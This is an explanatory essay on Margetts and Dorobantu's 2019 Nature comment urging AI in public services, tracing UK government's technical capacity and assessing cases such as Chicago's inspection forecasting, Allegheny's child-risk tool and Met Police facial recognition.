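# "Rethink government with AI": Margetts and Dorobantu's 2019 case for AI in public services

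## What did the 2019 comment argue?

Public bodies keep records on the people they deal with, such as who holds a driving licence, who claims a benefit and which child has changed school. In the late 2010s, a growing number of officials and researchers asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could use these records to improve policy and public services. In *Rethink government with AI*, a three-page comment published in *Nature* on 9 April 2019 (volume 568), Margetts and Dorobantu argued that it could, and urged policymakers to use data to make services "responsive, efficient and fair".

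"Rethink government with AI" was a comment in *Nature*, an opinion article in which specialists argue for a course of action rather than present a new study. The account below relies on the comment's abstract, press coverage from April 2019 and Margetts and Dorobantu's later writing. Their later writing sometimes goes further than the coverage, so it matters when each claim was made.

### The authors and their programme

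Helen Margetts took a first degree in mathematics and worked as a computer scientist in the private sector before she turned to politics. She told Pearson in *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI* that as a master's student at the London School of Economics, she noticed that nobody mentioned computers when they talked about government. She has studied government's computer systems ever since. In 2019 she was a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute and directed the public policy programme of The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Her deputy there was Cosmina Dorobantu, an economist who had spent five years at Google and who, according to the biography for her later talk *Rethinking Government with AI*, had joined the Turing to set the programme up.

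The programme opened on 9 May 2018. *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2018) listed its aims, which included improving public services, setting ethical foundations for the use of data in policy, and restoring government's former position as a leader in technology. According to Dorobantu's slides, *Rethink government with data science and AI* (2022), the team chose its work by meeting hundreds of policymakers and asking what worried them, what data they could access and what expertise they had. By autumn 2019, seventy public bodies had asked for help, including nine local authorities and eight police forces.

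Margetts and Dorobantu were therefore part of the effort they were recommending. They knew many agencies' problems at first hand and had a professional interest in public bodies adopting AI.

### From surveys to transactional data

The comment opened by complaining that governments "have been slow to apply" AI to their policies and services, while businesses were already applying it to the data that people generate every day. Flood (2019) quoted this complaint that month in *Could AI be the only way to deliver truly personalised citizen services?*, an article for the trade site Think Digital Partners.

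Lack of interest does not explain the gap, at least in Britain. Dorobantu counted 15 UK government announcements that mentioned data science or AI in 2015 and 271 in 2018, though the count measures talk more than use. She attributes the lag to several causes, starting with a shortage of technical staff inside government, but the argument that Flood reports is mainly about data.

Margetts and Dorobantu argued that governments make policy with information collected for that purpose, such as surveys and official series from national statistical offices. Governments, they wrote, "have no tradition of using transactional data about people's actual behaviour". Transactional data are the records an agency accumulates as it deals with people, such as licence renewals or benefit claims, and are not created for research.

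Margetts and Dorobantu used vehicle licensing as an example. They wrote that a licensing authority's databases hold information about people's cars, how often the police stop them, how many accidents they have, whether they pay their road tax on time, and when they gained or lost their licences. A survey could ask drivers about all of this, but it would cover only a sample of them at one moment, and some would misremember or be less than truthful about their accidents. The authority adds to its records with every renewal and late payment. Flood quotes no particular policy that the databases would improve, though preventing traffic deaths is among the hoped-for benefits.

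Speed is part of AI's appeal. In *AI for policy*, Dorobantu and Margetts (2021) complained that official statistics take months and sometimes years to compile and verify. In *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, Margetts (2022) recalls that during the pandemic, data on deaths in the UK reached policymakers only several weeks after people had died.

Trendall (2019) interviewed Margetts and Dorobantu for Civil Service World that October, and Margetts gave one reason why governments had not used their records. For most of the history of government, the records sat in filing cabinets. A clerk can pull out one person's file to check a detail, but finding a pattern across a million paper files takes more labour than any agency can spare. The first generations of government computers did not change this much, Margetts writes, because they too produced little data that anyone could analyse. Ordinary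 administration now produces digital records as a by-product, but governments still habitually ignore them even though the original reason no longer applies.

Transactional data also have gaps. A benefits office has no record of people who could have claimed but never did, and a count of police stops depends on where officers patrol as well as on how people drive. Surveys are still better for learning about people who have no contact with an agency, so the argument is strongest as a case for using both surveys and transactional data.

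### Machine learning and agent computing

"Rethink government with AI" turns to AI because no official can read millions of records. Margetts uses the term broadly. In her 2022 essay, it covers machine learning and agent computing, which have little in common except that both need a lot of data.

Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to classify or predict new cases. Dorobantu gives the example of recognising dogs: a programmer supplies many photographs labelled to show which contain a dog, the software adjusts itself until its answers match the labels, and it can then label new photographs. Its success depends on the number, quality and variety of the photographs it was trained on, so software trained only on terriers may fail to recognise a Great Dane. Dorobantu's slides also include what she calls a terrible joke, in which a machine learning algorithm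 walks into a bar and, when the bartender asks for its order, replies, "what is everyone else having?" The joke refers to the way the software bases its guess about a new case on what happened in older ones.

Margetts explained to Pearson that the first government computer systems ran on rules of the form "if this then do that", much as a bureaucracy does. For road tax, a rule-based system might send a reminder to every driver whose payment is ten days late, and anyone can read that rule and dispute it. A machine learning system would instead go through years of payment records, find what late payers tended to have in common, and pick out the drivers likely to pay late next time. Nobody wrote down the rule it uses, and an official may struggle to explain why it picked one driver and not another.

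Agent computing simulates many individual people or firms, each following rules, to see how a policy would affect the whole. Dorobantu borrows an illustration from Rob Axtell, a researcher who builds such models. The old way to study traffic is to calculate its density from an equation that includes population, roads and the state of the economy. The new way is to simulate every vehicle on a road network, give each one a few rules, such as slowing down when the car in front is close, and let the jams form. A planner can then close a lane in the simulation and see where the queue goes without disrupting real traffic.

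Economists built such simulations in the 1960s and 1970s, but Margetts calls them "toy models". They contained hardly any data and did badly when researchers compared them with real situations. Axtell's model of the US private sector starts with 120 million workers and is meant to reproduce six million firms, three million job changers a month and 100,000 start-ups a month.

### The proposed uses

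Flood's account begins with personalised services. Schools could tailor teaching to each child, and doctors could tailor care to a patient's genes and lifestyle. Dorobantu and Margetts later compared this to Netflix's use of machine learning to recommend films to each viewer, and added social care to the services that could work similarly. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is. Margetts notes that biased targeting of customers by a company like Amazon may cause offence, but a biased decision about a benefit claim or a prison sentence does far greater harm.

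Better forecasts would help agencies plan. An education department can predict next year's demand for school places, and Margetts suggests doing the same for prisons and children's care facilities. These are aggregate forecasts, meaning they predict a total. A bad one wastes money or leaves a school short of teachers, but it does not label any individual.

Margetts and Dorobantu also wanted to send health and safety inspectors to sites where problems were likely, instead of choosing sites at random. Their later examples were restaurants that might fail a food safety inspection and water pipes that might crack. Suppose that 5 in every 100 restaurants would fail. An inspector who makes 200 visits at random will find about 10 failures. If a model can identify a group in which 20 in every 100 would fail, the same number of visits to that group will find about 40. The share of flagged cases that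 are correct, 20% here, is the system's precision. Random visits also show how common failure is among restaurants that nobody suspects, a benefit that the proposal, as Flood quotes it, does not mention. An agency that stops random visits entirely will collect data only on the kinds of places its model already flags.

Forecasts about individuals are more controversial, as Flood remarks. Software might use children's earlier dealings with public agencies to identify those likely to drop out of school, or those at risk, so that authorities could "target scarce resources". The output is an individual risk score, the predicted probability that an event will happen to one named person. Margetts describes how quickly and naturally a council moves from estimating how many children will suffer abuse or neglect to asking "which children?"

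The same figure means something different when applied to one child. If 65 of every 100 children with a certain history come to harm, a planner can budget for 65, but a social worker cannot tell from the number whether a particular child will be one of them. Margetts calls the meaning of such a score "highly ambiguous". Within months of the comment, Dorobantu told Trendall that local authorities without enough social workers were looking to this kind of software, and that the more important question was whether anyone should write it at all.

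The comment gave its most developed example for simulation. Flood reports that the Bank of England was modelling the UK housing market to test measures against financial risk. *Macroprudential policy in an agent-based model of the UK housing market* (Baptista, Farmer and colleagues, 2016) describes a model of this kind, which three Bank staff built with three Oxford researchers. The Bank issued the paper as a staff working paper, so it represents the researchers' views and not Bank policy.

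Their simulation moves forward a month at a time and contains households, one bank that stands for all mortgage lenders, and a central bank that sets the lending rules. Households form, age and die, and another household inherits what they owned. They earn, spend, and decide whether to rent, buy or sell, and some become landlords. The researchers used the simulation to study a type of rule that the Bank of England introduced in October 2014, which said that no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages could be worth 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. Such a rule is straightforward to represent with thousands of different households but awkward with one average household, because it stops only some borrowers. When Baptista and colleagues imposed a limit of this type, the swings in house prices became milder.

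The researchers acknowledge that modellers often choose the behavioural rules arbitrarily, that causes are hard to trace, and that they did not design the model to make forecasts. The model also leaves out defaults, which is a large omission in a tool for thinking about financial risk. When a simulated household cannot pay its mortgage, the program gives it the cash. The model also weakens the comment's contrast between surveys and transactional data, because the researchers needed both to set its numbers. They relied mostly on household surveys and on housing-market sources such as loan-by-loan mortgage records and Land Registry sales.

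Later papers summarise the uses as three tasks: detection, prediction and simulation. Margetts (2022) cites the comment for these, as does *Artificial intelligence in government* (Straub, Morgan and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote. Detection means taking in information about the world outside government, for example by spotting financial scams or hate speech online. The labels fit Flood's list only loosely. Margetts treats inspections as prediction, and personalisation has no label of its own, though she and Dorobantu gave it a separate heading in 2021.

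Saving money was a secondary aim. Margetts and Dorobantu wrote that the pay-offs "go well beyond cutting costs", and even suggested that AI could make government less biased. Dorobantu told Trendall that an agency that treats AI as a way to save money will not invest enough to make it work.

### Governing with AI and governing AI

All of these are ways for a government to use AI in its own work, as a council does when it uses AI to forecast demand for school places. Regulating AI is a different job. It involves writing and enforcing rules for whoever builds or uses AI, such as rules on what banks must explain to a customer after software has refused a loan. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* makes the same distinction, between "governing with AI" and "governing AI".

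The comment's abstract and Flood's report are about using AI to govern. The Turing programme also advised on rules for AI, which Dorobantu's slides list as one of its four areas, alongside better services, better policymaking and ethics. The programme was helping the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, write guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions to the people affected by them.

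Margetts and Dorobantu connect regulating AI with using it most clearly when they write about regulators. Margetts points out that an agency responsible for online harms has to detect those harms or oversee the firms that do, and the firms have powerful machine learning. The agency therefore needs software that can sort hateful posts from harmless ones. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022), a report that Margetts and Dorobantu co-wrote, studied both how regulators could oversee activities that AI had changed and how they could use AI themselves. The connection is looser outside such agencies, because a government could regulate AI strictly and use very little of it, or do the reverse.

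## Why do governments lag behind companies in using AI?

Margetts and Dorobantu attribute the lag partly to agencies' habit of ignoring their own records. In her talk on rethinking government, Dorobantu also argued that governments will struggle with AI for the same reasons they struggled with earlier digital systems. They have few technical staff of their own who can build, buy and judge such systems, and they cannot match private salaries. They also find it hard to evaluate contractors' work, and past IT disasters have made a culture that was already wary of new technology even warier.

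Her slides list these causes without linking them, but each could easily make the others worse. A department that pays less than a bank hires few engineers, so it gives the work to a contractor. It then has nobody who can judge whether the contractor's price is fair or the code is good. If the project fails, senior officials have a reason to avoid the next one.

In October 2019, as a rough measure of in-house expertise, Dorobantu counted the LinkedIn users who described themselves as data scientists in 13 UK government departments. She found 162, including 37 in the Department for Education and one in the Department of Health and Social Care. The count misses anyone without a LinkedIn profile. Dorobantu presented it as a sign that departments were starting to build their own teams.

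### How governments lost their expertise

Governments were among the early leaders in computing. Margetts points out that the UK Post Office produced the world's first programmable digital computer in 1943, which codebreakers used at Bletchley Park. In *The political economy of digital government* (2024), Margetts and Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, write that British, American and Australian government departments were still leaders in large-scale computing into the 1960s. They drew on documents, more than 45 interviews with senior officials, technology leaders and politicians, and their own long dealings with the UK civil service.

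Margetts and Dorobantu trace the decline to outsourcing. From the 1980s, governments handed their computing, and sometimes whole IT departments, to "systems integrators", large firms such as EDS, Capgemini and Fujitsu that build and run custom systems. Many agencies lost so much expertise that they could no longer act as informed customers. The largest British example was Aspire, a £10 billion contract that the tax agency, HMRC, signed in 2004 and later extended to 18 years. It took up 84% of HMRC's technology spending. In 2014 HMRC announced a plan to replace Aspire and take back control, but in 2022 Capgemini won a further contract, worth £235 million, to look after the old Aspire technology.

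The integrators were slow to put services online. By 2009, only 0.5% of the UK benefits department's dealings with the public took place online, though more than half of its claimants had broadband. Many officials had no internet access at work and had to go home to see what their own department offered on the web. The old systems also held back AI directly, because they yielded little data for machine learning.

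Besides fear of another IT disaster, Margetts and Dunleavy describe a cultural barrier. For years, officials told them that government could not copy private firms because it was too large and too sensitive and had to serve everyone. That became harder to argue in 2012, when Facebook reached a billion users. Between 2005 and 2007, senior British and Australian officials also said that "plain-cooking" websites were good enough, because people who had to pay tax or claim a benefit would turn up anyway. A shop, by contrast, loses customers if its website is poor.

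Disasters have sometimes led governments to build up their technical expertise, the opposite of the effect in Dorobantu's list. When the website for President Obama's healthcare reform crashed within hours of its launch in 2013, the White House brought in engineers from Silicon Valley to repair it. Some stayed, and the White House set up a permanent digital service under one of them. In Britain, pressure to cut spending after the financial crisis led to the Government Digital Service, a central team that grew to 800 people. The ten largest suppliers' share of the government technology market fell from 53% in 2013 to 39% in 2015, and the government then scaled the team down.

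The best evidence that outsourcing caused the lag comes from an earlier study by Margetts, Dunleavy and colleagues. They compared seven countries and found that digital government made less progress where the integrators had more power over their government clients. But seven countries is a small sample, and dominant suppliers may be a result of weak departments as well as a cause.

### How large is the gap?

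Some figures that Margetts and Dunleavy report complicate their account. A 2020 Stanford University study of 142 US federal departments and agencies found that 45% had experimented with AI or related machine learning tools. The agencies' own technologists had built 53% of the applications the researchers profiled, so outsourcing had not stripped the US government of all its technical talent.

The finding does not show that these agencies had caught up with companies, because it counts agencies that had only experimented with AI, and the Stanford researchers judged many of the tools less sophisticated than the private sector's. Agencies also had a reason to label projects as AI, since the 2020 US budget called for 5% cuts to everything except AI and quantum computing. Margetts and Dunleavy found that agencies protected digital projects by calling them AI.

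The reported share of British government bodies using AI has risen quickly. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses (Horton, 2024, *AI not widely used in government*). By 2026, all 30 departments in another survey were using it, according to Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* (2026). That article does not explain what counted as use, and the only person it cites is a partner in a public relations firm.

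Universal use is still believable, because AI now comes with ordinary office software. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) describes Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, as the main approved AI tool in central government. A department can therefore count as using AI if its staff summarise meetings with Copilot, even when none of its services has changed.

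For *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024), Bright, Enock and colleagues surveyed 938 people who worked in the NHS, schools, universities, social care and the emergency services in November 2023. They found that 22% used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in their work, but only 10% used decision-support AI, which might help a hospital decide which emergency patients to see first. Anyone with an internet connection can start using a chatbot, whereas an organisation that wants a decision-support system has to define a problem, buy or build the software and fit it into its procedures.

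Bright and colleagues recruited respondents through a website that pays people to answer surveys, so their sample probably leans towards people who are comfortable online. They also cite a finding that 8.2% of employees at global companies had used ChatGPT by early 2023. The figures differ too much in date and method to rank the two sectors, but they don't suggest that public employees were slower to start using chatbots.

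Changing a service is harder. Prediction and simulation, which Margetts and Dorobantu proposed in 2019, are a minority of the AI uses in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025). The review sorts 142 existing or possible uses in four large departments by type. Digital assistance, drafting and search account for 52 of them, while prediction accounts for 11, seven of which are at the Ministry of Justice, and simulation has no category.

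Companies are not clearly ahead in results either. The department found that only 8% of government AI projects showed measurable benefits, but the National Audit Office concluded in May 2026 that large savings had yet to appear in either government or commercial organisations. Saving a few minutes on each of many tasks rarely frees a usable block of time, and a report drafted in half the time may still wait a fortnight for approval.

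Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown raised similar doubts in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026). He chairs the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending. The Cabinet Office had estimated that AI could save each worker 26 minutes a day. Clifton-Brown presumed that the workers had reported the savings themselves, and asked whether the estimate accounted for licences, training and maintenance.

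### Skills, pay and old systems

The gap is clearest in staff and equipment. The department surveyed more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations for its review, and the results support most of Dorobantu's diagnosis. Half of the civil service's recruitment campaigns for digital and data jobs failed in 2024, up from 22% in 2019. The Public Accounts Committee reported that 70% of departments struggled to recruit and keep people with AI skills (Think Digital Partners, *Government faces uphill struggle with AI*, 2025).

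Pay is part of the reason. A technical architect in the civil service earned £30,000 a year less than one in the private sector, a gap of 36%, and cyber security specialists earned 35% less. For software developers the gap was only £5,000, or 10%, so pay alone cannot explain the shortage of developers. The department also found that the civil service had too many project managers and other non-technical staff relative to developers and other technical staff.

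Rules on hiring and budgets explain more of the lag. Of the £26 billion that the public sector spent on digital technology and data in 2023, less than a fifth went on permanent staff and 55% went to contractors, consultants and firms that run systems. The average contractor cost £182,000 a year, compared with £61,000 for a permanent employee. Managers still hired contractors because headcount limits, which were meant to save money, did not apply to contractors in the same way, and because they could often pay them from capital budgets, which are easier to obtain than money for salaries.

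The review also supports Dorobantu's point about judging contractors. Only 28% of the leaders thought their organisation could properly monitor its suppliers' performance, and in 2023 spending with firms that run government systems exceeded the value of the contracts by more than 50%. The environment department had no permanent team for AI and data science, so it outsourced AI development and then struggled to use the results.

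Expertise alone is not enough. The UK's vehicle licensing agency has relied mainly on its own technical staff since 2015 and trains many of its junior engineers itself. Yet it still handles 45,000 letters a day, and it had to delay repairs to a high-risk vehicle system when the money went to an urgent change in the law.

Dorobantu's list of causes omits old systems and scattered data, though Margetts's history accounts for both. In 2024 an estimated 28% of central government's systems were outdated "legacy" technology, up from 26% a year earlier. In *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 studies, consulted 21 experts and identified 13 data-related obstacles, including poor data quality and weak rules for managing data. They searched specifically for problems with data, so we cannot tell from their list whether data matters more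 than skills or pay.

The government now accepts much of this diagnosis. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, Mian (2026), the senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said the government aims to raise the share of civil servants in digital, data and cyber jobs from about 5% to 10% by 2030. The civil service had 555,000 staff at the end of 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026). If its size stays the same, it will need to recruit or retrain roughly 28,000 more specialists to meet the goal. Mian promised pay reform and several training schemes, but admitted that the government had no clear forecast of its demand for AI skills.

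### A digital centre of government

After Labour won the 2024 election, Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright's *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* recommended a strong central body for digital government, led by a senior civil servant and with a dedicated minister. Every large department and agency would also have a digital leader at the highest level and its own AI experts. One reason they gave was that generalists without the necessary expertise made most decisions about digital change.

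Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had already promised to bring the central digital teams together, so the authors were partly building on a government decision. The government carried out the plan in January 2025 with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A blueprint for modern digital government* (2025), which set up a new and larger Government Digital Service. Margetts told Pearson that September that Labour had created a strong centre, but she complained that ministers always talked about productivity gains. She asked, "what about what you need to invest?"

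The Public Accounts Committee doubted that the centre had enough power over the rest of government. Mian confirmed in July 2026 that departments still choose their own digital goals and investments, while the centre advises them and reviews their progress. Departments appear to be giving digital leaders more senior posts. In January 2025 only four central departments had a digital leader on their executive committee, but Mian's letter refers to departmental digital chiefs at director-general level, the rank that Margetts and her co-authors had suggested.

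### Help from academics

Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright also wanted the government to bring in new research partners who could give independent advice. Dorobantu had already argued in her earlier talk that independent academics have a duty to help governments make the most of AI. Academics can supply expertise that a department cannot afford to hire, and can judge a contractor's proposal without having a product to sell.

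The Turing's public policy programme put this idea into practice. Its team of seven matched public bodies with researchers, and by autumn 2019 it oversaw more than 25 projects involving over 65 academics from ten universities. One project predicted air quality in London, and another measured hate speech online. A third used agent computing to help developing countries set priorities among the United Nations' development goals. It simulated a central authority that divides up a budget, officials who may divert some of the money, and the effects that progress in one policy area has on another.

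The team was too small to replace expertise inside government, given how many public bodies were asking for help. Academics can build or review a model, but an agency still needs people to run it, repair it and notice when its predictions are wrong. The arrangement also depended on an institute whose priorities could change.

In July 2025, Kyle told the Turing to reorient its work towards defence and national security and threatened to withdraw its funding if it refused, according to the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*. The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September amid staff unrest. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* reported an allegation that the institute's leaders had told staff that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy.

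Margetts and Dorobantu, by then joint directors of the policy programme, had both left. On 3 September a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's view of the programme's possible closure. Vallance (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, replied for the government on 19 September that the institute was consulting on plans to focus on fewer projects and, as an independent organisation, was handling this internally. He did not confirm a closure or assess what its effects would be.

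In October the institute announced a new programme covering defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health (Horton, 2025, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*). Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that the institute closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit, but does not say whether any of them belonged to the policy programme.

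The programme's current status is unclear. In May 2026 the Alan Turing Institute's website still had a public policy section, including the page *Public policy impacts*, but pages can stay online long after a team has gone. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds the institute, has since called for significant change in some areas. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the institute was to draw up a new plan with its incoming chief executive by September 2026.

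## How have the proposed uses worked in practice?

### Restaurant inspections

Chicago began using machine learning to schedule restaurant inspections in 2015, four years before the comment appeared. The program tests the same idea as the examples Flood reports, though it is not one of them. The city published its code and data, so outsiders could check the results.

Chicago has more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors. The city's *Food Inspection Forecasting* describes how it tested a model for prioritizing inspections before using it. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their usual order and found 258 with at least one critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature, including 141 (55%) in the first half of the period. Analysts then used older records to estimate each establishment's chance of a critical violation,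 and reordered the same visits on paper, riskiest first. In the new order, 178 of the 258 (69%) fell in the first half, and inspectors would have reached those 258 establishments about seven and a half days sooner on average.

The gain looks smaller when measured as the share of early visits that found a critical violation. That share would have risen from roughly 17% to 22% of the about 818 visits in the first half.

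Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, examined the published code and found a more serious problem. The model calculates a probability from a weighted sum of factors, including past violations, the weather and nearby burglaries, but it gives the most weight to which inspectors made the previous visit. One group of inspectors had found critical violations on 41% of their visits, and another group on only 2%. In the model, a critical violation at the last visit multiplies the odds of finding one at the next by about 1.5. A last visit from the group with the 41% record multiplies those odds by 4.7, even if that visit found nothing wrong.

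The model therefore put all 99 restaurants that this group had last visited among the first 234 inspections. Inspectors cited 43 of the 99, so the factor has some predictive value. But a citation depends on both how strict the inspector is and how dirty the kitchen is, and Kannan and colleagues could not separate the two. They recommended dropping the factor because restaurants can't choose their inspectors.

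The test on paper also assumed that a restaurant cited on one day would have been cited on any other day in the two months. This is doubtful for food temperature violations, which are more common in summer.

Results from after the launch are less encouraging. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if the model was helping to catch problems earlier, routine visits should find at least as many violations as before, and visits prompted by complaints should find the same number or fewer. After January 2015, violation rates rose for both kinds of visit. Better training may have made inspectors stricter, or the mix of restaurants may have changed, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the model helped.

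Chicago made one good design choice. The model changes only the order of routine visits, not how often they happen, so inspectors still visit the restaurants it rates as low-risk and the city keeps collecting data on them.

### Children at risk

The best-known risk score for children comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, software used since August 2016 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, the tool helps county staff called screeners decide whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse.

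Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain how the current version calculates its score. For each child in the household, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses child protection, court and jail records for everyone named in the report, including parents and other adults in the household, along with the child's birth record. Race is not a factor in the model.

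The screener sees only the highest score in the household, on a scale from 1 to 20. The scale is a ranking, so a 20 puts the family in the top band of risk but does not mean that removal is certain. If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk warning instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. The investigators who visit the family never see the score, so it cannot directly influence the removals it is supposed to predict.

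The county hired two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to evaluate the tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 from afterwards. Of the children whom screeners sent for investigation, a larger share afterwards needed further action or came back to the county's attention within 60 days. Part of this improvement faded, more quickly for Black children than for white children. Screeners may also have become slightly worse at choosing which cases to close without an investigation.

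The county later updated the model, but the tool's effect was hard to isolate in the second evaluation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, found that removals within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points among children whom screeners had sent for investigation. But they also fell by 1.5 points among children in the abuse reports, for which the tool was not used. The 1.2-point difference is a better guide to the tool's possible effect, though it is uncertain because the county changed other policies at the same time and the pandemic began partway through the study.

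Rittenhouse and colleagues studied racial disparities in the handling of about 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to order an investigation if a report involved a Black child than if it involved only white children. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the tool was introduced. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or roughly half, and the result was similar when the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group. This is the strongest evidence in the tool's favour, although Rittenhouse's co-authors Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool.

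They also found that screeners made fewer errors for both groups of children. However, the researchers defined errors by whether a child was later removed from home, which is a decision made by officials and a judge. If a child suffers abuse that nobody discovers, closing the case still counts as correct.

Greater fairness on average does not resolve every complaint an individual family may have. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objects to the use of records from the criminal justice and behavioural health systems, because those systems have treated some communities worse than others. It adds that the model uses facts families cannot change, and so offers them "no way to escape their pasts".

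Tests of similar models in England went badly. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research body, spent 18 months building models with data from four local authorities. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reported the results in 2020. The researchers tried to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child would go into care within a year of an assessment, and built four versions of each model. None of the models reached the researchers' target of 65% precision, which they said was lower than they would recommend for real use.

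On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their warnings were wrong. Suppose 100 children in a district are heading for serious trouble. A model with these averages would flag 20 of them, along with 30 children who are not. It would miss the other 80, and a social worker who trusted the software might be less inclined to help them.

Adding the text of social workers' case notes did not reliably improve the results. Michael Sanders, who led the research body and co-wrote the study, had expected it to help. He suggested that case notes change too much as staff leave and working methods evolve. One of the few reassuring results was that the models showed no systematic bias beyond any already in their data, according to *Automating analysis*, the University of Oxford's summary of a later talk by Sanders. Hackney council abandoned a commercial system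 in late 2019 because it did not bring the expected benefits.

The English and American results conflict less than they seem to. The English researchers measured how often a model's warnings were right, while the Allegheny evaluators tested whether screeners made better decisions with a score than without one. Even a mediocre model can do better than a hurried person who has no time to read the files. Allegheny also had better data. Margetts points out that its model could use records of a child's and family's dealings with state agencies throughout their lives, and that local authorities rarely have similar records.

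Even a model that reached 65% would be hard to use for decisions about individual families. If 100 children each have a 65% chance of needing a child protection plan, and their cases are independent, the number who need one will probably fall between 55 and 75, because errors on individual children largely cancel out. That forecast is good enough for planning. But if the council acts on all 100 scores, it will intervene in about 35 families that did not need it.

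How much this matters depends on what the council does next. An unneeded offer of voluntary help may only lead to an awkward conversation, whereas an unwarranted investigation can do a family real damage. So 65% might be high enough to justify the offer but far too low to justify the investigation. The council also needs to know its model's error rates before it can choose. Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026), in *Beware the algorithm*, reviewed 37 studies of prediction in children's services and found that most gave limited information on error rates and rarely examined the harm that false warnings cause.

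### Simulated policies

Simulations are harder to evaluate because a planner usually compares one hypothetical future with another. Researchers published a simulation of a limit on large mortgages almost two years after the Bank of England's own limit took effect. Their simulation helps to explain the policy, but it cannot show how much of any later calm in the housing market was due to it.

Policy Priority Inference, the Turing project on the United Nations' development goals, addresses how a government with a limited budget should decide what to work on first. The UN tracks its 17 goals with 232 indicators, and published data do not show a government's actual priorities.

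As Dorobantu describes it, the simulation starts with a country's current indicators, its targets, and a network of links between policy areas. At each step, a central authority gives more money to the areas that are furthest from their targets. The officials in charge of each area spend some of the money as intended and may keep the rest for themselves. The authority can punish those it catches, and officials adjust their behaviour according to what has benefited them. The indicators then rise or stall, and the next step begins. By running the simulation with different budgets, researchers can look for areas where extra money would also help other areas, and for areas where it would be lost to corruption.

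Margetts and Dorobantu cite a model's estimate that moving 10% of funds could improve Colombia's performance against its targets by up to 50%. Colombia did not test this by moving the money, and 50% is the most favourable case. The estimate depends on the links between policy areas and on the assumed behaviour of officials, both of which are hard to check. It is a good reason to examine a budget more closely, but a finance minister would want evidence from real spending before relying on it.

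### Facial recognition

Police use of facial recognition is the clearest example of a system that improved after a terrible start. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares them with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. In her talk on rethinking government, Dorobantu used the Metropolitan Police's trial at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival as a warning. The software produced 35 matches, of which 30 were plainly wrong. Officers stopped the other five people to check their identities, and only one had been matched correctly. The watchlist was out of date, and the police no longer wanted that person.

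One of the system's 35 matches was correct, a precision of about 3%. Dorobantu put the success rate at zero, which is also fair, since the correct match was of no use to the police.

The force's recent figures are far better. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and led to 962 arrests. There were ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people flagged, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. At the 2025 Carnival, the force made 61 arrests over two days.

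The force prefers to quote a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Almost any system looks good by this measure, because very few people who walk past are on the list. If the 2017 cameras had scanned a million Carnival visitors, their 34 wrong matches would have given a rate of only 0.0034%. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is more informative. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, precision was at least 962 out of 972, or about 99%.

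High precision means that the software usually recognises the right person, but it does not show that the police had good reason to look for them. The watchlist includes people under court orders as well as suspects. Officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders at the 2025 Carnival and found that three had broken their conditions. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, argued that the cameras were mostly not finding serious wanted criminals and called the technology "a mass surveillance tool".

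Eight of the ten people in the false alerts were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the proportion depends partly on where the police put the cameras. The force says the National Physical Laboratory tested the software and found it balanced across ethnic groups at the settings officers use.

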